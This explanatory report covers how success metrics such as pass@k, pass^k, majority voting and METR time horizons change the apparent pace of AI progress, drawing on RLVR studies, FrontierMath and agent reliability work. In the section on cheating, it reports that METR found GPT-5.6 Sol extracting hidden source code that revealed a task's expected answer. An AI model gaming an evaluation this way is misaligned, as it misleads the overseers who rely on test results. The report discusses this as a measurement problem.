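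The researchers also compared which problems each model solved. Of the 30 AIME problems, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained version solved 19 of those 23. Random guessing with 1,024 attempts per problem would also be expected to solve 19, so these totals mean little until someone checks the reasoning. The programming results are harder to attribute to luck, because guessing almost never produces a program that passes all its tests. Of about 50 problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the base model solved 23 and the trained version solved 20, including only one that the base model missed.

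In a separate experiment, Yue and colleagues trained a Qwen model on problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems, and tested it at several stages on 821 others:

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, before pass@256 had fallen much. The base model's lead also depended on the training method. Three of the six methods the team tried produced models with a higher pass@256 than the base model on these problems, though by less than one point.

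Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR had made the models more likely to use ways of reasoning they already had, and had taught them no fundamentally new ones. As further evidence, they found that a base model assigned high probabilities to the trained model's responses, though they checked this on only two problems. By contrast, a distilled model, which learns from solutions written by a stronger model, did better than its base model at every k.

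The claim that training added no new ability depends on the any-success standard. If training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 1% to 80%, pass@256 rises only from 92% to almost 100%. The model has still gained a capability by Harding and Sharadin's definition, because it couldn't solve the problem reliably before and now comes much closer to doing so. Yue and colleagues' results are better evidence about where the solutions come from than about what the trained model can do.

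### Checking the reasoning by hand

Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection that base models reach high scores at large k by guessing. They read the responses to the hardest problems, those on which a model's success rate was below 5% but above zero, and counted how many problems had at least one correct answer with sound reasoning behind it:

| Test | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
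| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024, after filtering | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

For the AIME, the researchers first tried to remove problems with guessable answers. They had the base model answer each problem immediately, without reasoning, and dropped any it occasionally got right, which removed 12 of the 30. On the other 18, the base model still overtook the trained one as k grew. The base model had also solved a seventh hard problem, but they left it out because the solution skipped steps and they couldn't decide whether it was sound.

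These checks make it unlikely that the base models' rare successes were all luck. But the GSM8K problems are grade-school level, and six AIME problems are a very small sample. With five sound cases out of six, the true share could be from 36% to nearly 100%.

One of the two base-model solutions that Yue and colleagues print as correct also shows how hard it is to define sound reasoning. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. After several false starts, the model chose a valid formula that required subtracting 905 from 2,024. It had added up both numbers incorrectly, so it subtracted 805 from 1,924 instead. Both numbers were 100 too small, so the errors canceled out and the model got the right answer, 73. A teacher would probably give this solution most of the marks, but someone who requires every step to be correct would have to reject it.

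### Requiring correct reasoning

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure called CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if the answer and every step of the chain of thought (the written reasoning) are correct. CoT-Pass@K is otherwise calculated in the same way as pass@k.

The study compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by RLVR. Under plain pass@k, the base model again caught up. Under the stricter measure, the trained model stayed well ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every K up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because that test came out after the base model's training data had been collected, so the model couldn't have memorized the answers.

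Two examples show how a base model can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning. On a problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola, its solution wrongly treated the rhombus as a square and confused its center with a point on the curve, but still arrived at the correct answer, 480. On a problem about a tetrahedron, the model set up some equations, stated that the values had been calculated, and gave the correct answer, 104, without doing the calculation. It may have guessed the number or reproduced it from its training data.

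There were too many solutions to check by hand, so Wen and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter language model from DeepSeek check the reasoning in each one three times. They reported results under three rules, which counted the reasoning as correct if it passed at least one check, a majority of them, or all three.

Repeated checks reduce the judge's random errors but not a consistent bias. The judge's instructions count missing steps as errors, so if base models tend to write shorter solutions, it may reject some that are sketchy but sound, which would exaggerate the trained model's lead. Accepting unsound solutions from the base model would make the lead look smaller. Suppose the base model reaches the right answer through bad reasoning in 20 of 1,024 attempts, and the judge wrongly accepts 5% of such solutions. The judge then has a 64% chance of accepting at least one, which is enough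 for the problem to count as solved at K = 1,024.

Wen and colleagues themselves checked some of the judge's verdicts on hard problems, and report that at least one of the three rules gave the right verdict in every case. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because whenever the three checks disagree, the most lenient rule accepts the solution and the strictest rejects it, so one of them has to be right. The result shows only that the judge didn't make the same mistake in all three checks on those problems. A better test would be to have mathematicians grade a random sample of solutions from both models, without knowing which model wrote them, and to publish the judge's error rates for each model.

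The trained model had only a small lead on MATH-500 and on AMC23, another competition, where the base model could often find a sound solution within a few attempts. On Minerva, where Yue and colleagues had measured the nine-point gap, RLVR brought no improvement even under the stricter measure. Wen and colleagues suggest the reason is that Minerva has many physics questions and free-form answers, while the model had trained only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

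They also offer a mathematical argument that RLVR rewards sound reasoning even though it checks only the final answer. Let c be the share of responses with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the chance that unsound reasoning does. The average reward is cα + (1 − c)β. Sound responses have an average reward of α, which exceeds the overall average by (1 − c)(α − β). In a large group of attempts, their average advantage is therefore approximately:

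(1 − c)(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive whenever sound reasoning is more likely to give the right answer, so training makes sound reasoning more common.

The argument explains why models improve on problems they already solve fairly often, but it doesn't show that they learn to solve new ones. The formula assumes a large group of attempts that includes some successes. But if a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 attempts contains no success 85% of the time, and training then gets no signal from that problem.

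Wen and colleagues make a good case that plain pass@k exaggerates what base models can do on the AIME. They don't overturn the finding on programming problems, where guessing isn't a plausible explanation, but they cite one conflicting result. The developers of AceReason-Nemotron found that their model kept its lead over its starting model on a newer version of LiveCodeBench.

### Requiring a minimum success rate

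Dragoi and colleagues, who introduced the threshold curve in *Beyond Pass@k*, address guessing without checking the reasoning. They count a problem only if the model's success rate on it reaches a minimum. They illustrate the need for a minimum with probability problems from OMEGA, a collection of computer-generated mathematics tasks. The test set has only 30 distinct answers. With 8,192 attempts per problem, the starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reached a pass@k of 100%, but so would random guessing.

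On a version of these problems that differed from the training problems, the starting model scored well above the trained ones at large k. It also scored high on the threshold curve at success rates below 1%, but its score had dropped sharply by 2.5%. Most of its lead therefore came from problems it solved less than once in 40 attempts.

The researchers trained the same model with several RLVR methods and tested the results on five OMEGA tasks, again on problems unlike those in training:

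| Model | Pass@1 | Success rate of at least 20% | Success rate of at least 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 8.3% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| GRPO | 17.9% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| GSPO | 18.0% | 20.3% | 15.4% |
| PPO | 18.4% | 22.7% | 13.7% |
| KL-Cov | 28.3% | 33.6% | 23.3% |

The last two columns give the share of problems on which the model reached each success rate. Before training, the model solved only about 1% of problems at least 80% of the time. KL-Cov, a method that keeps the model's responses from becoming too uniform during training, raised that share to 23%. The threshold also affects how the other methods rank, with GRPO ahead of GSPO at 20% but behind it at 80%.

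A threshold excludes random guessers only if it is higher than their success rate. With 30 possible answers, guessing succeeds 3.3% of the time, so a guesser would pass a threshold of 2.5% on every problem. The thresholds of 20% and 80% are safely above 3.3%, but Dragoi and colleagues give no particular argument for those two numbers.

Their results support the view that training gives models abilities in Jaster's sense. They don't refute Yue and colleagues, who agree that trained models succeed more often but asked whether the solutions were new. A 20% threshold excludes lucky guesses, but it also excludes a correct program that a model writes for a hard problem once in 100 attempts, which nobody would call a guess. Checking the reasoning is therefore a better way to tell whether a success was luck, though a threshold better shows whether a user can depend on the model.

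### Why rare solutions disappear

Research in 2026 has shifted from whether base models overtake trained ones to when and why. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, traces the trained models' disadvantage to problems that the base model solves rarely, with a success rate between about 0.2% and 10%. The lower limit corresponds to a 40% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts.

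If every attempt in a group fails, all the rewards equal the average, so every advantage is zero and the problem has no direct effect on the model. For a problem with a 1% success rate, this happens in 92% of groups of eight attempts. Meanwhile, training on easier problems changes the same parameters and makes the model's responses less varied. According to Zhou, the rare correct solution can become too unlikely to appear before training has reinforced it, even though nothing in the training rewards the wrong answers.

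To test this explanation, he changed the training so that the base model first tries each problem eight times. If all eight attempts fail, the method keeps the trained model's responses to that problem close to the base model's; otherwise, training proceeds as usual. Across three training runs on Omni-MATH, this improved both pass@1 and success at large k compared with ordinary GRPO. In a separate analysis of 3,000 problems, training with ordinary GRPO made the model stop solving some problems in the rarely solved group, as he had predicted, while his method kept more of the rare solutions.

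Zhou's results are evidence against interpreting Yue and colleagues' finding as a limit on reinforcement learning in general. At least part of the decline at large k is a side effect of how current methods treat hard problems, and a fairly simple change reduces it. Zhou doesn't claim, however, that his method finds new kinds of solutions.

### Adding solutions with a teacher

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) use three rounds of training to try to extend the range of problems a model can solve. In each round, the model attempts every training problem 256 times, which identifies the problems it solves rarely and those it never solves. A teacher model then writes solutions to 20 problems near the limit of what the model being trained can solve, and that model learns from them. Finally, training continues with ordinary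 GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

They applied this to five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on MATH-500 and two years of the AIME. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Before training, the five models had failed all 256 attempts in 538 cases, where a case is one model on one problem. After training, they solved 226 of these. But 350 cases in total were still unsolved or newly unsolved, so the models must have failed 38 that they had solved before.

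This is stronger evidence that training can extend what a model solves, but the teacher's solutions make it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a stronger model's solutions improves pass@k at every k. The new result is that as few as 20 such solutions per round may be enough, if they cover the right problems.

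Some of the starting scores are suspiciously low. A random guesser would score about 23% on the AIME at pass@256, but three of the five starting models scored between 10% and 20% on the 2025 test. One of them was the DeepSeek model that Wen and colleagues had trusted to check competition solutions. It solved only 15.2% of MATH-500 with one attempt, while the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 49.8%. Perhaps the test cut off its long responses before it reached an answer. If so, some of the improvement may have come from learning to finish in time, which is useful but isn't a new way of reasoning.

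### Agents that search for information

Yue and colleagues suggested that reinforcement learning might add more when a model can act, see the result and act again. Zhai, Shao and colleagues tested this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (April 2026), using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a search tool. Some questions require two searches in sequence. For example, the agent has to find out who directed a film before it can look up the director's nationality. Other questions compare two things, which the agent can look up in either order. The researchers trained the agent on 200 questions and tested it on 100 new ones of each type, with 64 attempts per question and up to five rounds of searching per attempt. They also gave it 100 mathematics problems without the tool.

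| Test | Solved at least once before training | After training | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two searches in sequence | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |
| Two separate searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |

On the questions with two searches in sequence, the usual pattern was reversed. After training, the agent did slightly worse with one attempt (33.5%, down from 36.3%), equally well with about four attempts, and four percentage points better with 64. Zhai and colleagues call this a genuine expansion of what the agent can do.

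The numbers are too small to support that conclusion. If each of the six changes were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur 22% of the time. The mathematics results show how much can change by chance, since six problems changed even though training on search questions had no obvious reason to affect them. Combining both types of search question gives stronger evidence, with ten gains and two losses, but the paper's main claim is about searches in sequence.

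The comparison with imitation training is more persuasive. When the same model learned to imitate example solutions to the same 200 questions, it gained three of the questions involving two searches in sequence and lost seven. The agent trained by reinforcement learning solved nine of these questions that the imitating agent never solved, and the imitating agent solved only one that the other agent never did. Imitation also made the agent's searches much less varied. In 64 attempts at a question, it used about 15 different search sequences on average, compared with 40 for the original model and 46 for the agent trained by reinforcement learning.

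Zhai and colleagues define an expansion as solving a question that the original model could not solve with any number of attempts. Yet they say the gains came from training that shifted probability towards strategies the original model already had, which is close to what Yue and colleagues say about mathematics. If the original model had those strategies, it could presumably have answered the five new questions with more attempts. Sixty-four failures don't rule this out, because a model with a 1% success rate has a 53% chance of failing 64 times in a row.

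## How the choice of metric changes the apparent pace of progress

Suppose a company releases six versions of a model, and the success rate rises from 10% for the first to 99% for the last. For simplicity, assume that each version has the same success rate on every task and, for majority voting, that each question has only two possible answers.

| Version | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Vote over 9 attempts | Pass^8 |
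|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 57% | 0.1% | practically 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 94% | 10% | 0.007% |
| 3 | 50% | 99.6% | 50% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 70% | over 99.9% | 90% | 6% |
| 5 | 90% | practically 100% | 99.9% | 43% |
| 6 | 99% | practically 100% | practically 100% | 92% |

The model's pass@8 score is close to its maximum by the second version and hardly changes after that. Its pass^8 score barely moves for three releases, then rises from 6% to 92% over the last two. With majority voting, the largest gain comes in the middle releases. The underlying improvement is the same in all three cases, so an apparent plateau or sudden leap may be due to the choice of metric.

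The slopes of the two formulas, k(1 − p)^(k−1) for pass@k and kp^(k−1) for pass^k, determine the size of the distortion. With k = 8, raising p from 10% to 11% adds almost four percentage points to pass@8 and practically nothing to pass^8, while raising it from 90% to 91% adds four points to pass^8 and practically nothing to pass@8.

Models can also go straight from always failing a task to always solving it. If the first version always solved 10% of the tasks and always failed the rest, the second always solved 30%, and so on, all four columns would be the same. The metrics show different rates of progress only to the extent that models solve tasks occasionally before they solve them regularly. If that happens with most tasks, pass@k is an early indication of what later models will solve on the first attempt.

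### Occasional successes on FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, tried to use pass@k in this way in October 2025. Its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* covers the 290 unpublished problems in Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath, the benchmark's three lower levels of difficulty. The answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, so lucky guesses are not a concern. The best single-run score at the time was 29%.

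Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on the problems 32 times and also had 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that can search the web:

| Attempts | GPT-5 | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 27% |
| 2 | 35% | 34% |
| 4 | 39% | 40% |
| 8 | 43% | 45% |
| 16 | 45% | 49% |
| 32 | 46% | – |

GPT-5 was ahead with one attempt and behind with four or more. Each doubling of attempts raised scores by less than the one before, and by the end it added only about 1.5 points for GPT-5. Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5's score would level off below 50%. As a check, it gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and all 1,000 attempts failed.

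This makes it unlikely that many of the unsolved problems had a success rate of around 1%, since a problem with that rate has only a 27% chance of remaining unsolved after 132 attempts. It doesn't rule out much lower rates. Epoch AI gives the example of a problem with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. The model would then solve the problem about once in a thousand attempts, and would need 709 attempts for a 50% chance of solving it at least once.

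The runs Epoch AI had on file, which came from many models, had together solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. To guess the ceiling, Epoch AI added one percentage point for further GPT-5 runs, six for ChatGPT Agent and six for all the other models, for a total of 70%. It also proposed that when a model reached 70% in a single run, one could count how many of the problems it solved were ones that earlier models had already solved at least once. Gains on those problems would mean better reliability, while gains on the others would mean new capability.

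### Real gains and corrected problems

Results over the next few months were consistent with the idea that occasional successes become regular ones. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March 2026, scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 in a single run. That is slightly more than GPT-5, released seven months earlier, had scored in 32 runs. Pro models use more computing power per answer, so some of this gain may come from extra computation within one attempt.

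Progress on Tier 4, a separate set of research-level problems, did not come only from greater reliability. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that by October 2025 models had solved only nine of its 48 unpublished problems, counting every run of every model. Five months later, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 in one run, including at least nine that no model was known to have solved by October.

The October count probably missed some problems that the models of the time could have solved with more attempts. GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems in each of two runs, but only four were the same, so a third or fourth run might well have added to the list. The list would still have had to double to account for GPT-5.4 Pro's score.

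In June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath after an audit found errors in 42% of the problems. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 123 corrections and five removals in Tiers 1–3, and 12 corrections and seven removals in Tier 4. On the day of the release, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced that Claude Fable 5 had scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4 of the new version. By September, the best score on FrontierMath was about 94%, according to Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review of AI forecasts.

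Part of the rise from 29% to 94% in eleven months comes from the corrections. Epoch AI found that models rank in a similar order on the new version but score higher across the board.

For Tier 4, simple counting still shows a real advance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports a score of 98%, which would be 40 of the 41 remaining unpublished problems. Models had solved at most 20 of these by March, and Epoch AI corrected at most 12. GPT-6 Astra therefore solved at least eight problems that no model had solved by March and that had never needed correction.

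The same count is inconclusive for Tiers 1–3. A score of 87% there is about 248 of 285 problems, while the 165 problems solved by October 2025 and the 123 that Epoch AI later corrected add up to 288. In principle, the whole gain could have come from corrections and from solving the original 165 more reliably.

The errors also change the meaning of the 70% ceiling. Epoch AI had allowed for faults in up to 10% of the problems, but its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. If the answer key was impossible to match on a third of the 290 problems, the models of October 2025 had already solved 165 of the other 193 or so, which is 85%. That figure is an upper limit, because a model can sometimes match a faulty key, for instance by reading an ambiguous question the way its author did. Even so, the ceiling was probably due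 in large part to faults in the test. When a pass@k curve levels off, the curve alone doesn't show whether the remaining problems are too hard for the model or have no correct answer on file.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete at a fixed success rate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts an agent will succeed half the time. The 80% horizon uses an 80% success rate instead. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and software can score them.

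To find the horizon, METR has each model attempt about 230 tasks several times and fits a curve to the results. In METR's formula, the predicted success rate on a task of length t is:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h and β are numbers fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, the success rate is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

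horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For p = 80%, the term in brackets is 1/4, and for p = 95% it is 1/19. Two published horizons are therefore enough to calculate all the others. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both for six recent models, taken from METR's data file in October 2026. The last column below extends METR's curve to 95%, a figure METR doesn't publish.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 95% horizon (extrapolated) |
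|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 7 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 18 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 27 minutes |

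Claude Mythos Preview has a 50% horizon of 17.4 hours, which is 5.6 times its 80% horizon and means that β is about 0.8. At 95%, the formula gives a horizon 39 times shorter than the 50% one, or 27 minutes. On the same curve, the model handles about two days' work or half an hour's, depending on the success rate required.

If β were the same for every model, a stricter standard wouldn't change the rate of progress. The horizons at 50%, 80% and 95% would all double equally often, but the stricter ones would reach a given length later. METR's current fit has the 50% horizon doubling about every 129 days. At that pace, with Mythos Preview's curve, the 80% horizon would trail the 50% horizon by about 11 months and the 95% horizon would trail it by about 22. The delay would be longer at the seven-month doubling time that METR originally estimated, with the 80% horizon trailing by 17 months.

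Some direct evidence supports delays of this size. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. Eight months later, Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. So by spring 2026, a new model succeeded more than 80% of the time on the kind of software task that the best model had completed half the time in mid-2025.

Results for individual models are less regular. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.4 and the 80% horizon by only 1.4, while the extrapolated 95% horizon shrank. Readers discussing *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 post on the accelerating trend, noticed that the 50% and 80% lines had begun to separate after years of moving together. One called it a big break in the trend. Others suspected that noise had pushed up the recent 50% figures, as did some METR staff, according to one comment.

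The noise explanation seems more likely. METR compared a dozen or so ways of fitting the curve by testing how well each predicted results on tasks it hadn't seen. The version that used the same steepness (β) for all models did best. Differences in steepness between models are all that separates the trends at 50%, 80% and 95%, and including them didn't improve the predictions. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon, which is well over twice that of Opus 4.6, also counts against a lasting slowdown at the higher standard.

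### Why the 95% figure is weak

A few failures on very easy tasks can greatly change the curve's estimates for long tasks. METR took Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success. Although this only improved the results, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve became steeper once it no longer had to fit those early failures. The 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. With these two figures, the formula gives a 95% horizon of more than 20 minutes, up from 5.

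The shape of the curve is also an assumption. It predicts near-certain success on sufficiently short tasks, but models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. One of METR's alternative curves caps success at 99.5%, however short the task, so there would be no 99.9% horizon. For recent models, reasonable alternative curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The uncertainty in the 95% horizon must be larger still.

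The task lengths are uncertain as well. METR estimates that four out of five timed human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. It expects the errors to make 80% horizons generally look too short, and 50% horizons look too long for the strongest models. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of people METR knows, a problem that changing the success rate would not fix.

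METR gives similar reasons for not publishing a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. METR does expect horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% trends are so alike. That is a reasonable guess about the rate of growth, but it is little help in estimating how long a task a current model can do 99% of the time.

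### Why a horizon can't be converted into pass^k

METR's 50% success rate is an average over different tasks of similar length, so, like pass@1, it doesn't determine pass^k. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

If GPT-5 succeeded 50% of the time on the third of tasks with mixed results, its pass^8 across all these tasks would be about 33% and its pass@8 about 67%. If it succeeded 50% of the time on every task, its pass^8 would be 0.4% and its pass@8 99.6%. Even the better estimates rest on few attempts, since METR usually runs each task only six or eight times.

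The published horizons limit a model's pass^8 to between 17% and 80% on tasks at its 80% horizon. It would be 17% if every task had the same success rate, and 80% if the model always solved four-fifths of the tasks and never solved the others. Narrowing that range requires the results of the separate attempts at each task.

### Cheating and the end of the scale

The horizons of newer models are harder to measure at any success rate, because only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable, so its published trend ends with Mythos Preview.

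In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer. If cheating attempts count as failures, which is METR's usual rule, the model's 50% horizon is 11.3 hours. If they are excluded, the horizon is 71 hours, with an uncertainty range from 13 hours to more than a year of nonstop work. If they count as successes, it is over 270 hours.

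METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The highest is 24 times the lowest, a much wider gap than the usual one between 50% and 80% horizons. The criteria for counting a success can therefore matter more than how often the model has to succeed.

### Is 50% too low a bar?

When METR added Mythos Preview to its graph in May 2026, some commentators worried that the model had "broken" it because it could do nearly everything the tasks could test. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that this was true only at an arbitrary 50% success rate. The same tasks leave plenty of room for improvement at 80%, and more at 95%. He considers unreliability the main problem with generative AI, and wrote that a graph based on only 50% success doesn't address it at all. He added that without data at 95% or 99%, nobody knows whether the curves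 will keep rising at those levels.

Marcus is right that there is room for improvement. An 80% horizon of 3.1 hours is well within the range that METR's tasks cover, so the graph is nearing the limit of what those tasks can measure only at the lower success threshold. He is also right that there is no good data at 95%.

But the 50% horizon still tells us something about reliability, because models with longer horizons are usually also more reliable on shorter tasks. By METR's formula, Opus 4.5 would succeed on 67% of two-hour tasks and Mythos Preview on 85%. The implied failure rate fell by more than half in five months, although neither model is close to 99% success.

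The choice of 50% isn't quite arbitrary, because estimates are usually steadiest near the middle of the curve. Among the reasonable fits that METR tried for Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of two. This is a statistical reason to prefer 50%, but it doesn't help a company whose customers need 99% reliability.

A commenter on Marcus's post replied that a 50% success rate on 16-hour tasks is transformative where a person checks the work before using it, and a disaster where the output goes straight to a customer. These two cases correspond to the any-success and every-success standards. But checking two days' work may itself take hours, so even a careful user loses time with every failure.

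Requiring a fixed success rate may also make progress look too slow. People fail long tasks more often than short ones, so even a human expert might not reach 80% success at every length. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* instead looks for the task length at which the model's success curve crosses the human one. This method can give absurd results, such as the one in the title, and it is unstable: a stronger human baseline gave only 35.9 minutes. The author's estimate of when models would reach human level changed much less, from early to late 2026. The idea of comparing models with people rather than with a round number is sound, but it needs far better data on how often people fail.

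### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton study, gives Marcus's suspicion some support. Its final version covers 15 models from early 2024 to mid-2026, with five runs per task on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for a general assistant, and on the 26 valid airline tasks from τ-bench. The researchers conclude that accuracy rose quickly over those two years while reliability improved only slightly. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

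The reliability score is the average of three parts. Consistency measures how similar repeated runs are in outcome, steps taken and cost. Predictability measures how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Robustness measures how well the agent handles tool faults, format changes and rephrased instructions.

The outcome part of consistency needs care. With p̂ as the share of a task's runs that succeed, the formula is:

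outcome consistency = the average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²

With five runs, a task scores 1 if all five succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four agree, and 0.04 if the split is three to two. An earlier version of the study gave zero to every task without a unanimous result because of a statistical error. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains the correction and acknowledges four readers who spotted the error. The new formula gives some credit for partial agreement, but most of the credit still goes to tasks on which every run agrees.

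An agent that begins to solve tasks it used to fail will therefore become less consistent at first. The six versions in the table at the start of this section would score 0.64, 0.16, 0, 0.16, 0.64 and 0.96. The fifth, with a success rate of 90%, scores the same as the first, with 10%, and a model that never succeeded would score 1, higher than all six. For a single task, pass@2 minus pass^2 is 2p(1 − p), so outcome consistency is 1 minus twice the gap between them. It falls whenever the gap widens, even if both scores have gone up.

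Princeton's results show the same pattern. The least accurate agent, at 16.7%, has an outcome consistency of 0.80. An agent with 50.3% accuracy has the lowest consistency, 0.55, and one with 79.0% accuracy has the highest, 0.87. The researchers also found that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways of solving a task. Smaller models' outcomes may also be consistent partly because they fail the same hard tasks every time.

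The researchers deliberately separate consistency from accuracy, and there is a case for doing so. Suppose an agent always solves 20 of 100 kinds of request and always fails the other 80. Its owner knows exactly what to give it. A new version always solves 50, solves 30 half the time and always fails 20. Outcome consistency drops from 1 to 0.7, which correctly reflects that results are now unpredictable for 30 kinds of request. But the owner can also safely hand over 50 kinds, up from 20, and pass^8 rises from 20% to 50%, so few people would say the agent had become less reliable.

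The formula can't explain the whole lag, because outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the overall score. Much of the score also had little room to rise. Robustness is at least 0.92 out of 1 for 12 of the 15 agents. Overall reliability ranges from 0.69 to 0.87 across the agents, while their accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%. But a slower rise on a scale that starts near the top isn't good evidence of slower progress.

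Some of the more specific findings are stronger, and they don't depend on the consistency formula. Many models still do worse when someone merely rephrases the instructions. On GAIA, agents' confidence now matches their accuracy more closely on average, but they have not become noticeably better at telling which of their own answers are right, and some of the newest are worse at it. Both findings matter to anyone deciding which tasks to leave to an agent unsupervised.

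Plotting either pass^k or the share of tasks with a success rate of at least 95%, for successive models on the same corrected tasks, would better show whether agents are becoming more dependable. Both measures rise when an agent goes from occasional to regular success, and neither falls when it goes from never succeeding to succeeding occasionally.

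## Which standard announced AI achievements meet

Announcements of AI achievements rarely state which standard they use. Readers have to work it out from the number of attempts, who or what chose the result, and whether failed attempts count.

### Machine-checked proofs

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that he posted a four-page note and no paper. The proof was about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a proof-checking language.

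The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct the next day, using four criteria: the formal statement of the hypothesis must be right, the code must compile, it must prove exactly that statement, and the proof must pass the checkers. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports a separate check in which all 175,187 files compiled and an independently written checker found no errors.

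None of the four criteria concerns failed attempts, which don't weaken a machine-checked proof. But the extra checkers are more valuable when the search is long. If one attempt in 10,000 would produce a false proof that exploits a bug in a particular checker, a search with 10,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of producing at least one such proof. Several checkers written by different people in different programming languages are unlikely to share the bug.

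The proof is much weaker evidence of how often Claude would succeed on a comparable problem. At least one earlier attempt had failed. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had been unable to resolve the Riemann hypothesis but had found another new result while trying. Even if they had been independent attempts by the same system, one failure and one success would be consistent with a success rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%.

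Alpöge's work with Claude also doesn't divide neatly into attempts that each start afresh and end in one scored result. A mathematician working with a model can drop weak ideas early and ask for more on promising ones, and counting attempts doesn't capture this selection. The proof therefore shows what Claude and an expert number theorist can do together.

A system can use Lean to identify a correct proof, so the result meets the consensus standard as well as the any-success standard. It gives no evidence about whether the system meets the every-success standard. Repeating the test on the same theorem would show little, because later models can be trained on the published proof. A laboratory could instead choose a set of comparable open problems in advance, make several attempts at each and publish all the failures.

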